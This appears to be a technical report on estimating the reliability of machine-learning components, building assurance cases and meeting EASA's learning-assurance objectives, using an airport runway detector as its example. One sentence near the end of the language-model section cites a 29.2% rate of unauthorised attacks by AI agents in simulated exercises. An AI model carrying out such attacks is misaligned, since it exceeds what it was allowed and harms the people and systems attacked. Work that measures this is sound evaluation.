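An alternative is to draw random images from the neighbourhood and count how many the network gets wrong. This gives a probability instead of a proof. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, consider that more useful for reliability. One adversarial example somewhere near an image shows only that the network is imperfect, and every application tolerates some risk. (If somebody is deliberately looking for that one example, the worst case matters more.)

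Robustness alone does not make a network reliable, because a network that labels every image "clear" is perfectly robust. Robustness supports a claim about failures only when testers also require the label to be correct, a stricter property called astuteness. Even then, the claim covers only inputs close to the tested ones. Compared pixel by pixel, a photograph of a runway under snow is far from a photograph of the same runway in summer, so a test around the summer photograph does not cover it.

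### Combining robustness with the operational profile

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, use robustness to estimate a failure rate for the whole network. They divide the space of inputs into small cells, estimate the error rate λᵢ in each, and weight it by the probability Opᵢ that the next input falls in that cell:

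$$\lambda = \sum_i Op_i\,\lambda_i$$

With only three cells, the runway network might look like this:

| Cell | Share of inputs | Error rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Rain or dusk | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| Snow | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.0020 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.0038 |

More than half of the failures come from the cell that makes up 1% of the inputs. If a hard winter raised the share of snow to 3% and reduced the share of clear days by the same amount, the total failure rate would double to 0.0078, even though the network had not changed.

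The table also shows where to test. Of 10,000 images chosen at random, only about 100 would show snow. Allocating about 970 of the 10,000 tests to the snow cell, 2,160 to rain or dusk and the rest to clear days would reduce the standard error of the total by a third. Zhao and colleagues mention two earlier sampling methods, by Li and colleagues (2019) and Guerriero and colleagues (2021), that also aim to get more out of a limited number of tests, but neither used evidence about robustness.

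The full method has thousands of cells and works as follows:

1. Find the smallest distance between two data points with different labels, and make the cells smaller than that, so that each should have a single right label.
2. Estimate each cell's share of the inputs from the density of the data around it.
3. Take the right label from the data in the cell. If the cell contains none, let the network label random points in it and treat the majority answer as right.
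4. Draw random points in each cell, count the wrong answers and add up the weighted results. A cell with conflicting labels gets an error rate of 1.

The third step is the weak one. If no training image shows a snow-covered tug and the network consistently classifies such images as "clear", the method records "clear" as the right answer and reports no errors there. Zhao and colleagues state that the network must do better than random guessing in every cell, and they admit that this is a strong assumption when a network fails badly in some regions, which are the ones an authority most wants to know about.

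Their results suggest that this matters. They tried the method on three sets of points in a square and on two benchmarks of small images:

| Data | Error on the test set | Average error per cell | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, from a Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Points, sparse | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST digits | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.65% |
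| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

The method assumes that the data are a random sample of real use. If so, the ordinary test error is already a fair estimate of the failure rate, but the model's estimate for the sparse points is only about a tenth of that error. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the robustness of networks trained on such simple data. However, the gap is largest where data are sparse, which is also where the network's own answers must most often be treated as correct, and it nearly disappears where data are dense. Given this pattern, the third step seems to make the estimates too low.

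The paper's statistical bounds also need care. For the Siemens data, the printed upper bound at 97.5% is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. The method's formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate, which gives a bound of about 0.88% with the printed variance of 0.000004. Either the column labelled variance contains standard deviations or the calculation left out the square root.

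For the image benchmarks, dividing the whole input space into cells was impossible because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Zhao and colleagues compressed each image to 8 or 16 numbers, formed cells from those, and examined only the most frequently used cells. They omitted the variance, so these two estimates have no statistical confidence level. The estimate for CIFAR-10 is nearly three times the test error because the network often fails when the pixels change slightly. The method assumes that all points in a small neighbourhood are equally likely, without establishing whether a runway camera would ever produce such changes.

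Dong and colleagues extend the model to whole systems, with case studies on a simulated underwater vehicle and a real ground vehicle. From a safety target for the vehicle, they derive a failure rate that its network must not exceed, so that the estimate can be compared with it.

The operational profile remains the hardest input to obtain. It needs no labels, so an airport could build one from a year of camera images. But the MLEAP consortium tried many methods for checking whether a data set is complete and representative, and found none that it could rely on alone. Judging representativeness objectively requires already knowing how often everything occurs, which is what the data were supposed to show.

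### Adding prior evidence

The count of 4,603 tests assumes no prior knowledge of the network. An expert who has reviewed the training data, the robustness results and the vendor's earlier systems may have good reason to expect a low failure rate, and Bayesian statistics can combine that belief with the test results. But an ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a whole probability distribution over failure rates, which no expert has, and the details they invent to complete it can determine the answer.

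Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) consider an expert who makes one claim about a system's failure probability and states how confident they are in it. The calculation then assumes the least favourable distribution consistent with that claim and confidence.

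Suppose the expert is 90% sure that the miss rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and the authority wants to be 99% sure that it is below 1 in 1,000. Let θ be the expert's probability, a the rate in the expert's claim and b the authority's limit. In the least favourable case, the probability θ all sits at a, the worst rate the claim allows. The remaining 1 − θ sits just above b, where the network is unacceptable but most likely to survive the tests. After n tests without a failure, Bayes' theorem gives

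$$P(\text{rate} \le b) \ge \frac{\theta(1-a)^n}{\theta(1-a)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

The number of tests needed to reach 99% then depends heavily on the expert:

| Expert's probability that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Tests without failure needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7,543 |
| 50% | 5,103 |
| 90% | 2,663 |
| 99% | 0 |

An expert who is 99% sure makes testing unnecessary, which should worry the authority more than it pleases the vendor. A hesitant expert can make the requirement stricter than the 4,603 tests of the classical calculation. (The two are not quite comparable, since the 99% here is a degree of belief about this network and the other describes how often the procedure goes wrong.)

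The number of tests needed depends on the failure rate the expert claims as well as the expert's confidence in that claim. If the expert is 90% sure only that the rate is at most 1 in 2,000, the number rises from 2,663 to 4,793. If the expert's claim is exactly the authority's limit of 1 in 1,000, no number of tests will raise the confidence above 90%, because the system is equally likely to pass them whether its failure rate is just below the limit or just above it.

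Prior evidence does not make a claim of one failure in a billion hours practical to verify by testing either. Even if an expert is already 90% sure that the failure rate is ten times lower than that, reaching 95% confidence in the claim would take about 830 million hours of testing, or 95,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion in 1993. They found that after only 1,000 hours of testing, an observer can expect a median of a million hours to the next failure only if they essentially believed that figure at the start.

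Zhao and colleagues suggest that their reliability model could supply the prior for a network. This prior would at least be based on a calculation, but on the sparse points it would have put the failure rate near 0.8% for a network that got 8% of its test points wrong. An authority that accepted it as strong evidence would have taken some time to discover that the estimate was too low.

### Rare failures in language models

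Unlike the runway network, a language model samples its words at random, so a tester can estimate the probability that a query produces a harmful answer instead of only recording whether it did so once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere measure this probability for each query in a sample, observe how the highest value grows with the sample size, and extrapolate to larger numbers of queries. Their forecasts could predict unwanted behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

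Hydrologists estimate hundred-year floods from a few decades of records in much the same way. The method needs fewer tests than counting failures because it also learns from near misses. But like the reliability growth models, it assumes that a trend continues beyond the observed data, and it also assumes that the test queries resemble the ones users will send.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how to estimate the probability of outputs too rare for random sampling to find. On small models, searching for inputs that lead to the rare output and then correcting for the search worked better than extrapolating from the models' internal values, and both methods beat random sampling. The correction requires a precise description of how often each input occurs, so it depends on an operational profile, as the runway calculation does.

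Such a profile hardly exists yet for agents, so nobody can turn a rate from simulated exercises, such as the 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks, into a rate in service.

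## Uncertainty estimates in safety arguments and in operation

Besides a bound on the failure rate, the authority will want to know why that bound is low enough, whether the test images resemble the ones the camera will take, and what happens when the network is wrong. A vendor answers these questions in an assurance case.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the elements of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is an artefact such as a test report, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the two. Engineers often draw the case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

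### An assurance case for the runway network

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, provide reusable argument patterns for machine learning components and a process for producing the evidence. The process has six stages. For the runway network, the top claim might be that controllers can safely use it at this airport in daylight, with visibility above three kilometres and no snow. The vendor would support it roughly as follows:

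| AMLAS stage | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The vendor knows how the network's mistakes could endanger an aircraft | Hazard analysis, description of what controllers see and do |
| Safety requirements | One missed vehicle per 1,000 images of an occupied runway is a strict enough limit | Calculation from the airport's safety target |
| Data | The images represent the stated conditions and have the right labels | Collection records, label checks |
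| Model learning | The vendor chose and trained the network soundly | Training records, comparison of candidates |
| Verification | The network meets the limit on new images | 4,603 independent test images without a miss |
| Deployment | It still meets the limit when installed, and controllers can cope with its errors | Trials with the real camera and display |

The test of 4,603 images supports only the verification claim. If nobody photographed the runway in rain, the data claim fails, and so does the top claim, although the test result is still correct. A full case is much larger than this table. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians and reports that the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence.

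Uncertainty can enter a safety case in three ways. The vendor can measure a property such as the ECE or set coverage and offer it as evidence. The system can use an uncertainty estimate while it runs, for instance to send doubtful images to a controller. The assessors can also quantify their own doubt about the argument. Many writers call the opposite of this doubt "confidence", meaning a judgment about the whole case that is unrelated to the softmax value.

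According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), AMLAS always derives its safety requirements from the model's performance and robustness. A vendor who wants credit for good calibration therefore has to add a requirement for it and explain which hazard it reduces.

### From a safety target to a limit for the network

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows how to derive a limit from a safety target. His example is a network that detects "No Entry" signs from a taxiing aircraft, so that an emergency braking system can warn the pilots. The pilots also look for the signs themselves, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, which aviation guidance allows once in 1,000 flight hours. After dividing this allowance among the system's parts, the network may fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations, or one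 in 5,000. The rest of the derivation goes as follows:

1. The network processes 12 images while there is still time to stop. The software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them, so the warning fails if it misses the sign in 7 or more.
2. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of a failed warning is

$$\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}\,p^{\,i}(1-p)^{12-i}$$

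3. This equals the target at p ≈ 0.124. Pai sets a stricter limit of 0.1, which gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵.
4. To leave a margin, he allows the measured rate to differ from the true one by at most 0.012, half the gap between the two values. Hoeffding's inequality, with a 0.1% chance of a larger difference, then requires 26,393 independent images.

So the network is allowed to miss the sign in one image out of ten, which seems very lenient for an aircraft. The limit is this loose only because step 2 assumes that misses in different images are independent. Suppose low sun hides 1% of signs in every one of their 12 images, and the network misses each of the other signs in 9% of images. The average miss rate is still just under 10%, but more than 1% of warnings fail, which is over 50 times the target.

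Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, but says he assumes independence only to set the requirements, and that engineers must verify those requirements on realistic sequences. This works if they test the warning itself, sign by sign. By the earlier formula, they would need about 23,000 independent encounters with a sign, without a failed warning, to support the target with 99% statistical confidence. The derivation also leaves out false alarms, which Pai plans to add.

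### The uncertainty wrapper

Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German institute for software engineering, developed the uncertainty wrapper for use while a system runs. It surrounds a finished network with separate models that estimate how likely its answer is to be wrong. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) distinguishes three sources of uncertainty: the fit of the model, the quality of the input and use outside the intended scope. On the runway, with invented numbers, the wrapper would work like this:

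1. The vendor lists factors that affect image quality, such as rain and darkness. They can come from other instruments, such as a rain gauge.
2. A decision tree divides labelled images into groups with similar error rates, using only these factors.
3. For each group, the vendor counts the network's errors on images held out from training and computes an upper bound on the error rate.
4. In use, the wrapper finds the group for the current conditions and looks up its bound.
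5. A scope model estimates the probability that the system is outside its intended conditions. For a network that reads traffic signs, it might check the car's GPS position. For the runway, it might check for snow.
6. The wrapper combines the two estimates, and the system asks the controller to look if the result is too high.

| Group | Images | Errors | Observed rate | Upper bound at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
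| Dry day | 6,000 | 12 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Rain at dusk | 400 | 20 | 5% | 8% |
| Light fog | 40 | 0 | 0% | 11% |

Light fog has the highest bound, although the network made no errors in it, because 40 images are too few to show that the network works in those conditions. If it is raining at dusk and the scope model gives a 2% chance that the input is out of scope, the answer is right with a probability of at least 0.98 × 0.92 ≈ 0.90, so the wrapper would report an error probability of up to 10%.

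*Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (2018) gives two reasons to keep uncertainty estimates outside the network. First, estimates computed from development data may be overconfident on new inputs. Second, information that helps predict errors often doesn't help the network avoid them. For example, a rain gauge can help predict when a network might miss a tug on the runway, but it can't show whether a tug is there. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) applies the same design to numerical patient data, and *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) extends it to a series of measurements from one source.

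The wrapper gives every image in a group the same uncertainty estimate, so it cannot show which of two rainy images the network got wrong unless some factor separates them. A decision tree also has sharp boundaries, so slightly heavier rain could raise the estimate from 0.4% to 8%. The bounds hold only if new images in a group resemble the old ones.

Real data show how much a division by conditions can reveal. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, did not use a wrapper, but they sorted the results of an object detector by weather and time of day. The detector looked for people in 10,000 photographs of road scenes:

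| Conditions | People found | People missed | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 |

(The estimates add one hit and one miss to each row, which matters only in fog.) The overall figure of 65% hides the result in fog. Herd and colleagues list fog at dawn or dusk among the situations where performance appears adequate but needs more testing, which is inconsistent with their own counts. If the detector found 65% of people in fog, the chance of it finding 5 or fewer out of 22 would be below 1 in 10,000. This calculation assumes independent detections, which may be wrong because the 22 people may come from only a few photographs. Even so, the detector probably needs improvement as well as more tests.

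### Why a monitor needs its own evidence

A wrapper, a confidence threshold and a detector of unfamiliar inputs can all serve as monitors, which are meant to catch the network's mistakes. A mistake gets past both the network and the monitor with probability

$$P(\text{undetected error}) = P(\text{network errs}) \times P(\text{monitor misses it} \mid \text{network errs})$$

If the network errs once in 1,000 inputs and the monitor misses 5% of those errors, 1 input in 20,000 leads to an undetected error. If the two tend to fail on the same inputs and the monitor misses half of the errors, the rate is 1 in 2,000, ten times as high.

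The vendor therefore has to measure the monitor on the network's actual errors, which are scarce. To show with 99% statistical confidence that the monitor misses at most 5% of them, the vendor needs at least 90 errors, all caught by the monitor. If the network makes one error in 1,000 inputs, collecting 90 takes about 90,000 labelled images. The vendor could get errors faster by blurring images or adding artificial vehicles, but the monitor may catch those errors more easily than the ones that occur in service.

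A monitor that uses the network's internal values is likely to miss the same errors as the network. If the earlier layers do not distinguish a snow-covered tug from an empty runway, neither a softmax threshold nor a feature distance can reveal the tug. A radar or a second camera at another angle would fail for different reasons, though heavy snow might affect both. The safety case should also state the monitor's false-alarm rate, because a monitor can catch every error simply by flagging every image.

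### Uncertainty and operating conditions in valet parking

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, connect a network's uncertainty to its surroundings in a different way. Their example is a car that parks itself and must not hit a pedestrian while moving:

1. A hazard analysis identifies what could lead to a collision, such as failing to detect a person hidden behind an object.
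2. A fault tree breaks this down into causes, and each cause has measurable conditions, such as rain, fog, lighting and speed.
3. The tree becomes a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which a table gives the probability of each variable for every combination of its causes. Experts fill in the first tables, and simulation results can refine them.
4. Further variables represent the training data, the tests and the object detector's own uncertainty, which comes from Monte Carlo dropout.
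5. While the car drives, its sensors supply the current conditions, and the Bayesian network recalculates a score for the evidence in the safety case.

The same dropout result can therefore carry less weight in fog than in sunshine. This is reasonable because a network's own uncertainty estimate is least dependable in conditions that were rare in its training data. The prototype ran in a driving simulator, but the paper does not compare its scores with how often the detector was wrong, so a score of 0.8 has no established meaning yet.

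Some of the inputs are also questionable. The coverage score for a scenario is the share of samples that show it, so adding sunny images lowers the score for fog even if the number of foggy images stays the same. The system can also learn the limits of its operational design domain from simulated drives. In one example, for low sun angles, the learned rule accepts headlight levels up to about 60 lux and rejects brighter ones. This probably reflects the simulated drives used rather than a danger of bright headlights, so an engineer should review such rules before a car uses them.

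### Updating the argument during operation

An assurance case describes what was known at approval, but new results may support or undermine individual claims once the system is in service. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (SAC '26), Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) express the belief in each claim as a subjective-logic opinion and revise it during operation.

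Their example is a detector of traffic cones at roadworks. In tests, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives the performance claim a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then add some uncertainty because the test data may have flaws. In operation, the update works as follows:

1. A safety performance indicator, which is a measurement with a threshold, checks each frame. A frame is a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance.
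2. After every 10 frames, the numbers of good frames and violations form a new opinion.
3. Cumulative fusion adds this evidence to the existing opinion about the claim.
4. A second operation, the refuting challenger, moves part of the claim's belief to disbelief, in proportion to the belief that the indicator failed.

The fourth step deliberately departs from Bayesian statistics. After one violation in 10 frames, fusion alone would leave the claim's belief at about 0.956, because one bad frame has little effect against more than 2,400 test results. The belief in a failure is 1/12, and if the challenger moves that share of the claim's belief, 0.88 remains. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues want a prompt reaction because a violation may mean that the claim no longer holds.

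They tested the method in a driving simulator and report the results as curves. Belief fell after violations and recovered slowly. It rose in a scenario without violations, and much of the uncertainty remained after a short night scenario. The simulator supplied the cones' true positions. On a real road, the system would need another way to find out which cones it had missed, just as the runway network would need controllers to record what they saw.

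Over long periods, the penalty can make the belief very low even when violations are rare. As evidence accumulates, each frame that meets the threshold raises the belief by less, but each violation still removes a twelfth of it. If one frame in 1,000 is a violation, spread evenly, the belief would be only about 1% after a million frames. Giving old evidence less weight would limit this effect. In its present form, the belief is better suited to short-term warnings than to judging a system over years.

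*CUBICS* updates a separate opinion for each combination of conditions. If the system assigns an 80% probability to rain, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. In an artificial test with eight situations and 5,000 trials, the estimates converged on the failure rates that Herd and colleagues built in. The assumed starting value mattered more where data were scarce. Changing it from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the estimate for fog at dawn or dusk from 0.217 to 0.283, but changed the estimate for clear days by only 0.0004.

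Misjudging the weather is a more serious problem. Herd and colleagues report that wrongly sorted evidence raised both the estimates for difficult conditions and the uncertainty. But in their formula, uncertainty depends only on the amount of evidence, so adding wrongly sorted evidence lowers it. If 1% of the clear-day detections were wrongly assigned to the fog group, the estimate for fog would double from 0.25 to about 0.51, while the uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030. The system would then overestimate the detector in fog and treat that estimate as better supported than before.

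They also compare the combined opinion over all situations with one computed from pooled data. For people, both give an expected value of 0.653, but the combined opinion has about 21 times the uncertainty. They think this better reflects what is known. However, every situation starts with its own fixed amount of uncertainty, so dividing the same data into more situations raises the total even if the detector performs equally well in all of them. The separate estimates are more useful than this ratio, but the data for each quickly becomes sparse, since ten conditions with two values each already make 1,024 situations.

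### The dispute over numbers for arguments

Many researchers have tried to calculate how strongly the evidence in an assurance case supports its top claim. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined twelve such proposals for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks, one used weighted averages, and six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, including the belief triangle behind subjective logic.

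Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each proposal's example, then changed it to see whether the result remained plausible. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve proposals. For ten, they found no empirical assessment, only an example with a believable result. They repeat an earlier warning that the appearance of rigour can lead people to trust "superficially plausible nonsense", and conclude that these techniques need further validation before anyone uses them to approve a critical system.

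One of the proposals computes the belief that a program is correct as a weighted average of the belief in its specification and the belief in the proof that the program meets it. This calculation can go wrong. With equal weights, it gives 0.5 for a flawless proof and a specification that is certainly wrong, although proving that a program meets a wrong specification gives no reason to use it.

A counterexample shows that a method sometimes fails, but it does not show that the method does worse than assessors who use no numbers. Graydon and Holloway anticipate the reply that a method might be better on average. They answer that its proponents would need controlled experiments or historical studies to show this. That seems fair, because the proponents are asking an authority to rely on the result.

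Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, defend a limited use of numbers. In Assurance 2.0, their approach, assessors first check that the argument is logically sound and then search for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false. They estimate probabilities only after that, mainly to find weak points and decide where more evidence is worth gathering. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that words can mislead too, as when people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion. They also accept that careless use of numbers does harm, and cite the risk estimates made before the *Challenger* accident.

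Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend their earlier methods for general use. One multiplied the probabilities of all the supporting claims, and the other added up the doubts. If assessors were 95% sure of each of AMLAS's 34 pieces of evidence, multiplying the probabilities would give 17% confidence in the top claim, and adding the doubts would give 0%. They concede that such results are always very low and hardly depend on the argument.

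Their new method accounts for why a claim has several supports. If two analyses look for the same fault in different ways, the second can increase belief in the claim instead of reducing it. Suppose assessors are 90% sure that each analysis alone rules out the fault. The combined figure is 99% if the doubts are independent, but stays at 90% if both analyses would fail for the same reason. The same problem arises with the network and its monitor, and assessors usually have even less data on how two analyses fail together.

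Bloomfield and Rushby say the 2016 counterexamples do not affect the new method. Even if they are right, avoiding known counterexamples is not the validation Graydon and Holloway asked for. The probabilities are also still the assessors' own judgments. The newer methods for updating an argument during operation need the same validation, because a plausible curve in a simulator does not show that an authority would make better decisions with it.

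Assessors can still use the numbers to decide where to look for more evidence. In Assurance 2.0, the belief in a claim is the probability that the claim is true given the test result, multiplied by the belief that the conditions for using that test hold. Suppose assessors accept a probability of 0.99 that the runway network meets its limit, provided that the test images represent the airport's real conditions. If they are only 80% sure of that, their belief in the claim is 0.99 × 0.80 ≈ 0.79. More images from the same summer could raise it to 0.80 at most. To raise it further, the vendor has to photograph the missing conditions or exclude them from the claim.

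## What certification rules and standards ask for

To certify the runway network, the authority has to find that the system meets stated requirements, so a convincing safety case may not be enough. Most existing requirements were written for software that people program line by line. Aviation authorities have gone furthest in adapting them to trained networks.

### Why the rules for software do not fit a trained network

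Aviation authorities generally accept airborne software if its developers followed a standard called DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. Engineers write down what the system must do and break this down into detailed requirements.
2. Programmers write code for each requirement and record which lines implement it.
3. Testers derive tests from the requirements and run them.
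4. They measure structural coverage. Code that no test has run reveals a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for.

If a requirement states that an alarm must sound when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up, an assessor can find the few lines of code that do this and the tests that check them.

The corresponding requirement is that the runway network must return "occupied" when a vehicle is on the runway. No particular part of the network implements this. The details, such as what a tug looks like in the rain, are in the training images, and training spreads them over millions of weights. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people cannot interpret these weights, which limits how far a requirement can be traced to its implementation. An assessor therefore can't search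 the weights for behavior that no requirement calls for. Structural coverage does not help either, since a single image exercises the whole network.

EASA explains in its Concept Paper on machine learning that safety assessors treat only hardware as failing at random. They do not quantify software reliability, and rely on a disciplined development process to keep errors rare enough. For learned components, however, the agency expects performance metrics to give a conservative estimate of the probability of each kind of failure whenever the safety assessment is quantitative. The vendor would thus need a failure rate for the network but not for the program that displays its answers. EASA concedes in a footnote that relating probabilities in machine learning to safety analyses is difficult and needs more research.

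The network in service may also differ from the one the developers trained. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that networks are trained on powerful computers but often have to run on limited hardware. Converting a network may involve storing its weights with fewer bits. This can change the confidence values even if every label stays the same, so a vendor who chose an abstention threshold before the conversion should check it again afterwards.

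### Learning assurance

EASA's answer is *learning assurance*, which it defines in Issue 02 of the Concept Paper, published in March 2024. It consists of all the planned and systematic actions that show, at an adequate level of confidence, that the developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, and it must generalise and be robust enough. For the runway network, the main steps would be:

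1. Define what the network must do and its operational design domain.
2. Collect and label images that represent this domain, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. Choose the type of network and the acceptable values for each metric, then train it.
4. Verify the trained network on the test set.
5. Convert it for the computer at the airport and verify it again there.

EASA draws this process as a W, with one V for the learning and another for the system around it. The network must not continue to learn in service. If the developers change the data or the training after seeing the test results, they may need a new test set.

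For safety-related uses, the test set must share no data points with the training and validation sets. A vendor could still meet this requirement by training on nine images of a parked tug and testing on a tenth taken a minute later. The authority should ask for test images taken on different days from the training images.

EASA sorts AI systems into three levels by their authority, and the Concept Paper covers the first two. At Level 1, the system assists a person, who makes the decisions. At Level 2, the system can also decide and act, while a person oversees it and can override it. The runway network belongs to Level 1 because the controllers decide whether an aircraft may land.

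Assurance levels are a separate scale, based on how much harm a failure could do. For airborne equipment, they run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where its effect would be minor. At first, EASA will not accept learned components at level A or B, or at the corresponding levels for air traffic control. If controllers relied on the runway network alone, a missed vehicle could lead to a collision, so the network would probably fall into an excluded level. The vendor's best chance of approval is therefore to propose a procedure in which controllers still look out of the window, and to provide evidence that they follow it.

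### What EASA's objectives require

The Concept Paper states its requirements as numbered objectives. The table lists those that concern the measures in the earlier sections, with evidence that would suit the runway network. EASA does not prescribe this evidence.

| Subject and objectives | What the applicant should do | Suitable evidence for the runway network |
|---|---|---|
| Performance (SA-01, LM-09) | Choose metrics that reflect reliability and measure them on the test set | Rates of missed vehicles and false alarms, separately for day, night and rain |
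| Generalisation (LM-04, LM-14) | Give a numerical bound on the generalisation gap and verify it | A binomial bound from independent images of an occupied runway |
| Stability (LM-11, LM-12) | Analyse the effect of changes in training and of small disturbances in the input | Retraining with other seeds, tests with realistic camera noise |
| Robustness (LM-13) | Test adverse conditions, unfamiliar inputs and adversarial cases | Labelled images in heavy rain, images with the lens cap on, a search for adversarial examples |
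| Reported confidence (EXP-04, EXP-07) | Indicate the confidence in each output and monitor whether it stays within a specified level | The Brier score, plus the error rate and answer rate at the chosen threshold |

The applicant chooses nearly all the numbers. According to EASA, the applicant defines and documents the acceptable levels for the metrics, and these levels generally depend on the use.

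EASA asks for a generalisation bound but fixes neither its size nor the probability with which it must hold. Under a literal reading of objective LM-04, the vendor could meet it with a useless bound of 1,670 percentage points. A separate provision should prevent this by requiring the vendor to add a margin for the generalisation gap to the network's performance requirements. A useless bound would make those requirements impossible to meet.

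The choice between two valid bounds can still decide whether a network passes. A network tested on 4,603 images without a miss meets the authority's limit if the vendor uses the binomial calculation, but fails if the vendor uses Hoeffding's inequality.

EASA accepts that error bounds based on a neural network's complexity are often too large to be useful, and suggests computing bounds from a large test set instead. But in objective LM-14 it then asks the vendor to verify the bound "using the test data set". A bound computed from those images will always pass, so the check is meaningful only if it uses images that played no part in computing the bound. The agency also warns that these errors are averages, so a network with a good bound for the whole year could still perform badly during a week of fog.

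The objectives on stability and robustness are more specific about conditions. The disturbances in a stability test should be representative of the operational design domain, which excludes arbitrary pixel changes that no camera would produce. EASA considers formal proofs promising for robustness but notes that they are limited to local evaluations. Its examples of adverse conditions include snow and fog. The runway network's domain excludes snow, so the vendor would instead have to show that the system detects snow and hands over to the controller. EASA acknowledges that monitoring the limits of the domain is much harder for images than for a few sensor readings, and mentions detectors of unfamiliar inputs as a possible way to do it.

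### Uncertainty in the Concept Paper

EASA asks applicants to list the sources of uncertainty that affect the network and classify each as aleatoric or epistemic. Applicants should minimise aleatoric uncertainty as far as practicable and assess the remaining uncertainty at system level. They deal with epistemic uncertainty through learning assurance, for instance by adding suitable data.

Formulas fail to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, but this matters less here because a vendor can classify the causes of uncertainty without dividing an estimate into two parts. Some causes are still hard to classify. For example, EASA counts noisy labels as aleatoric, although a vendor could correct many of them by having someone check them again.

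Under Objective EXP-04, a system should be able to indicate the level of confidence in its output, "based on actual measurements or on quantification of the level of uncertainty". Network A's constant confidence of 0.98 would meet this wording because it comes from an actual measurement. Neither EXP-04 nor EXP-07 specifies a metric for the quality of the reported confidence. An authority that wants to exclude network A has to add a requirement about how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

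EASA calls calibration important in the part on surrogate models, which are networks that imitate a slower, more exact calculation. But it defines a calibrated model as one that "produces calibrated probabilities" and cites a technology company's blog. An applicant would learn more from the condition that Guo and colleagues use.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) observes that no regulatory guidelines specify which tools and methods to use to meet the objectives. This gives experienced applicants useful freedom, but two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether the same evidence is enough.

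### From guidance to European rules

The Concept Paper is not binding, and EASA does not promise approval to applicants who follow it. But in its May 2023 AI roadmap, EASA reported that it was already applying the first two papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for features that the ordinary rules do not cover. EASA's *Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* lists the first issue of the Concept Paper as advisory material.

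EASA is now turning the guidance into rules, and on 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes the NPA as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02 of the Concept Paper, so the paper's objectives are a reasonable guide to the direction of the rules, though not to their final wording.

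The comment period for EASA's proposal closed in early 2026. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes the proposal as the first of two steps. The second, a proposal planned for 2026, is meant to bring the general framework into the rules for each field of aviation. In a paper for a conference of civil aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) lists only the first proposal among its recent work.

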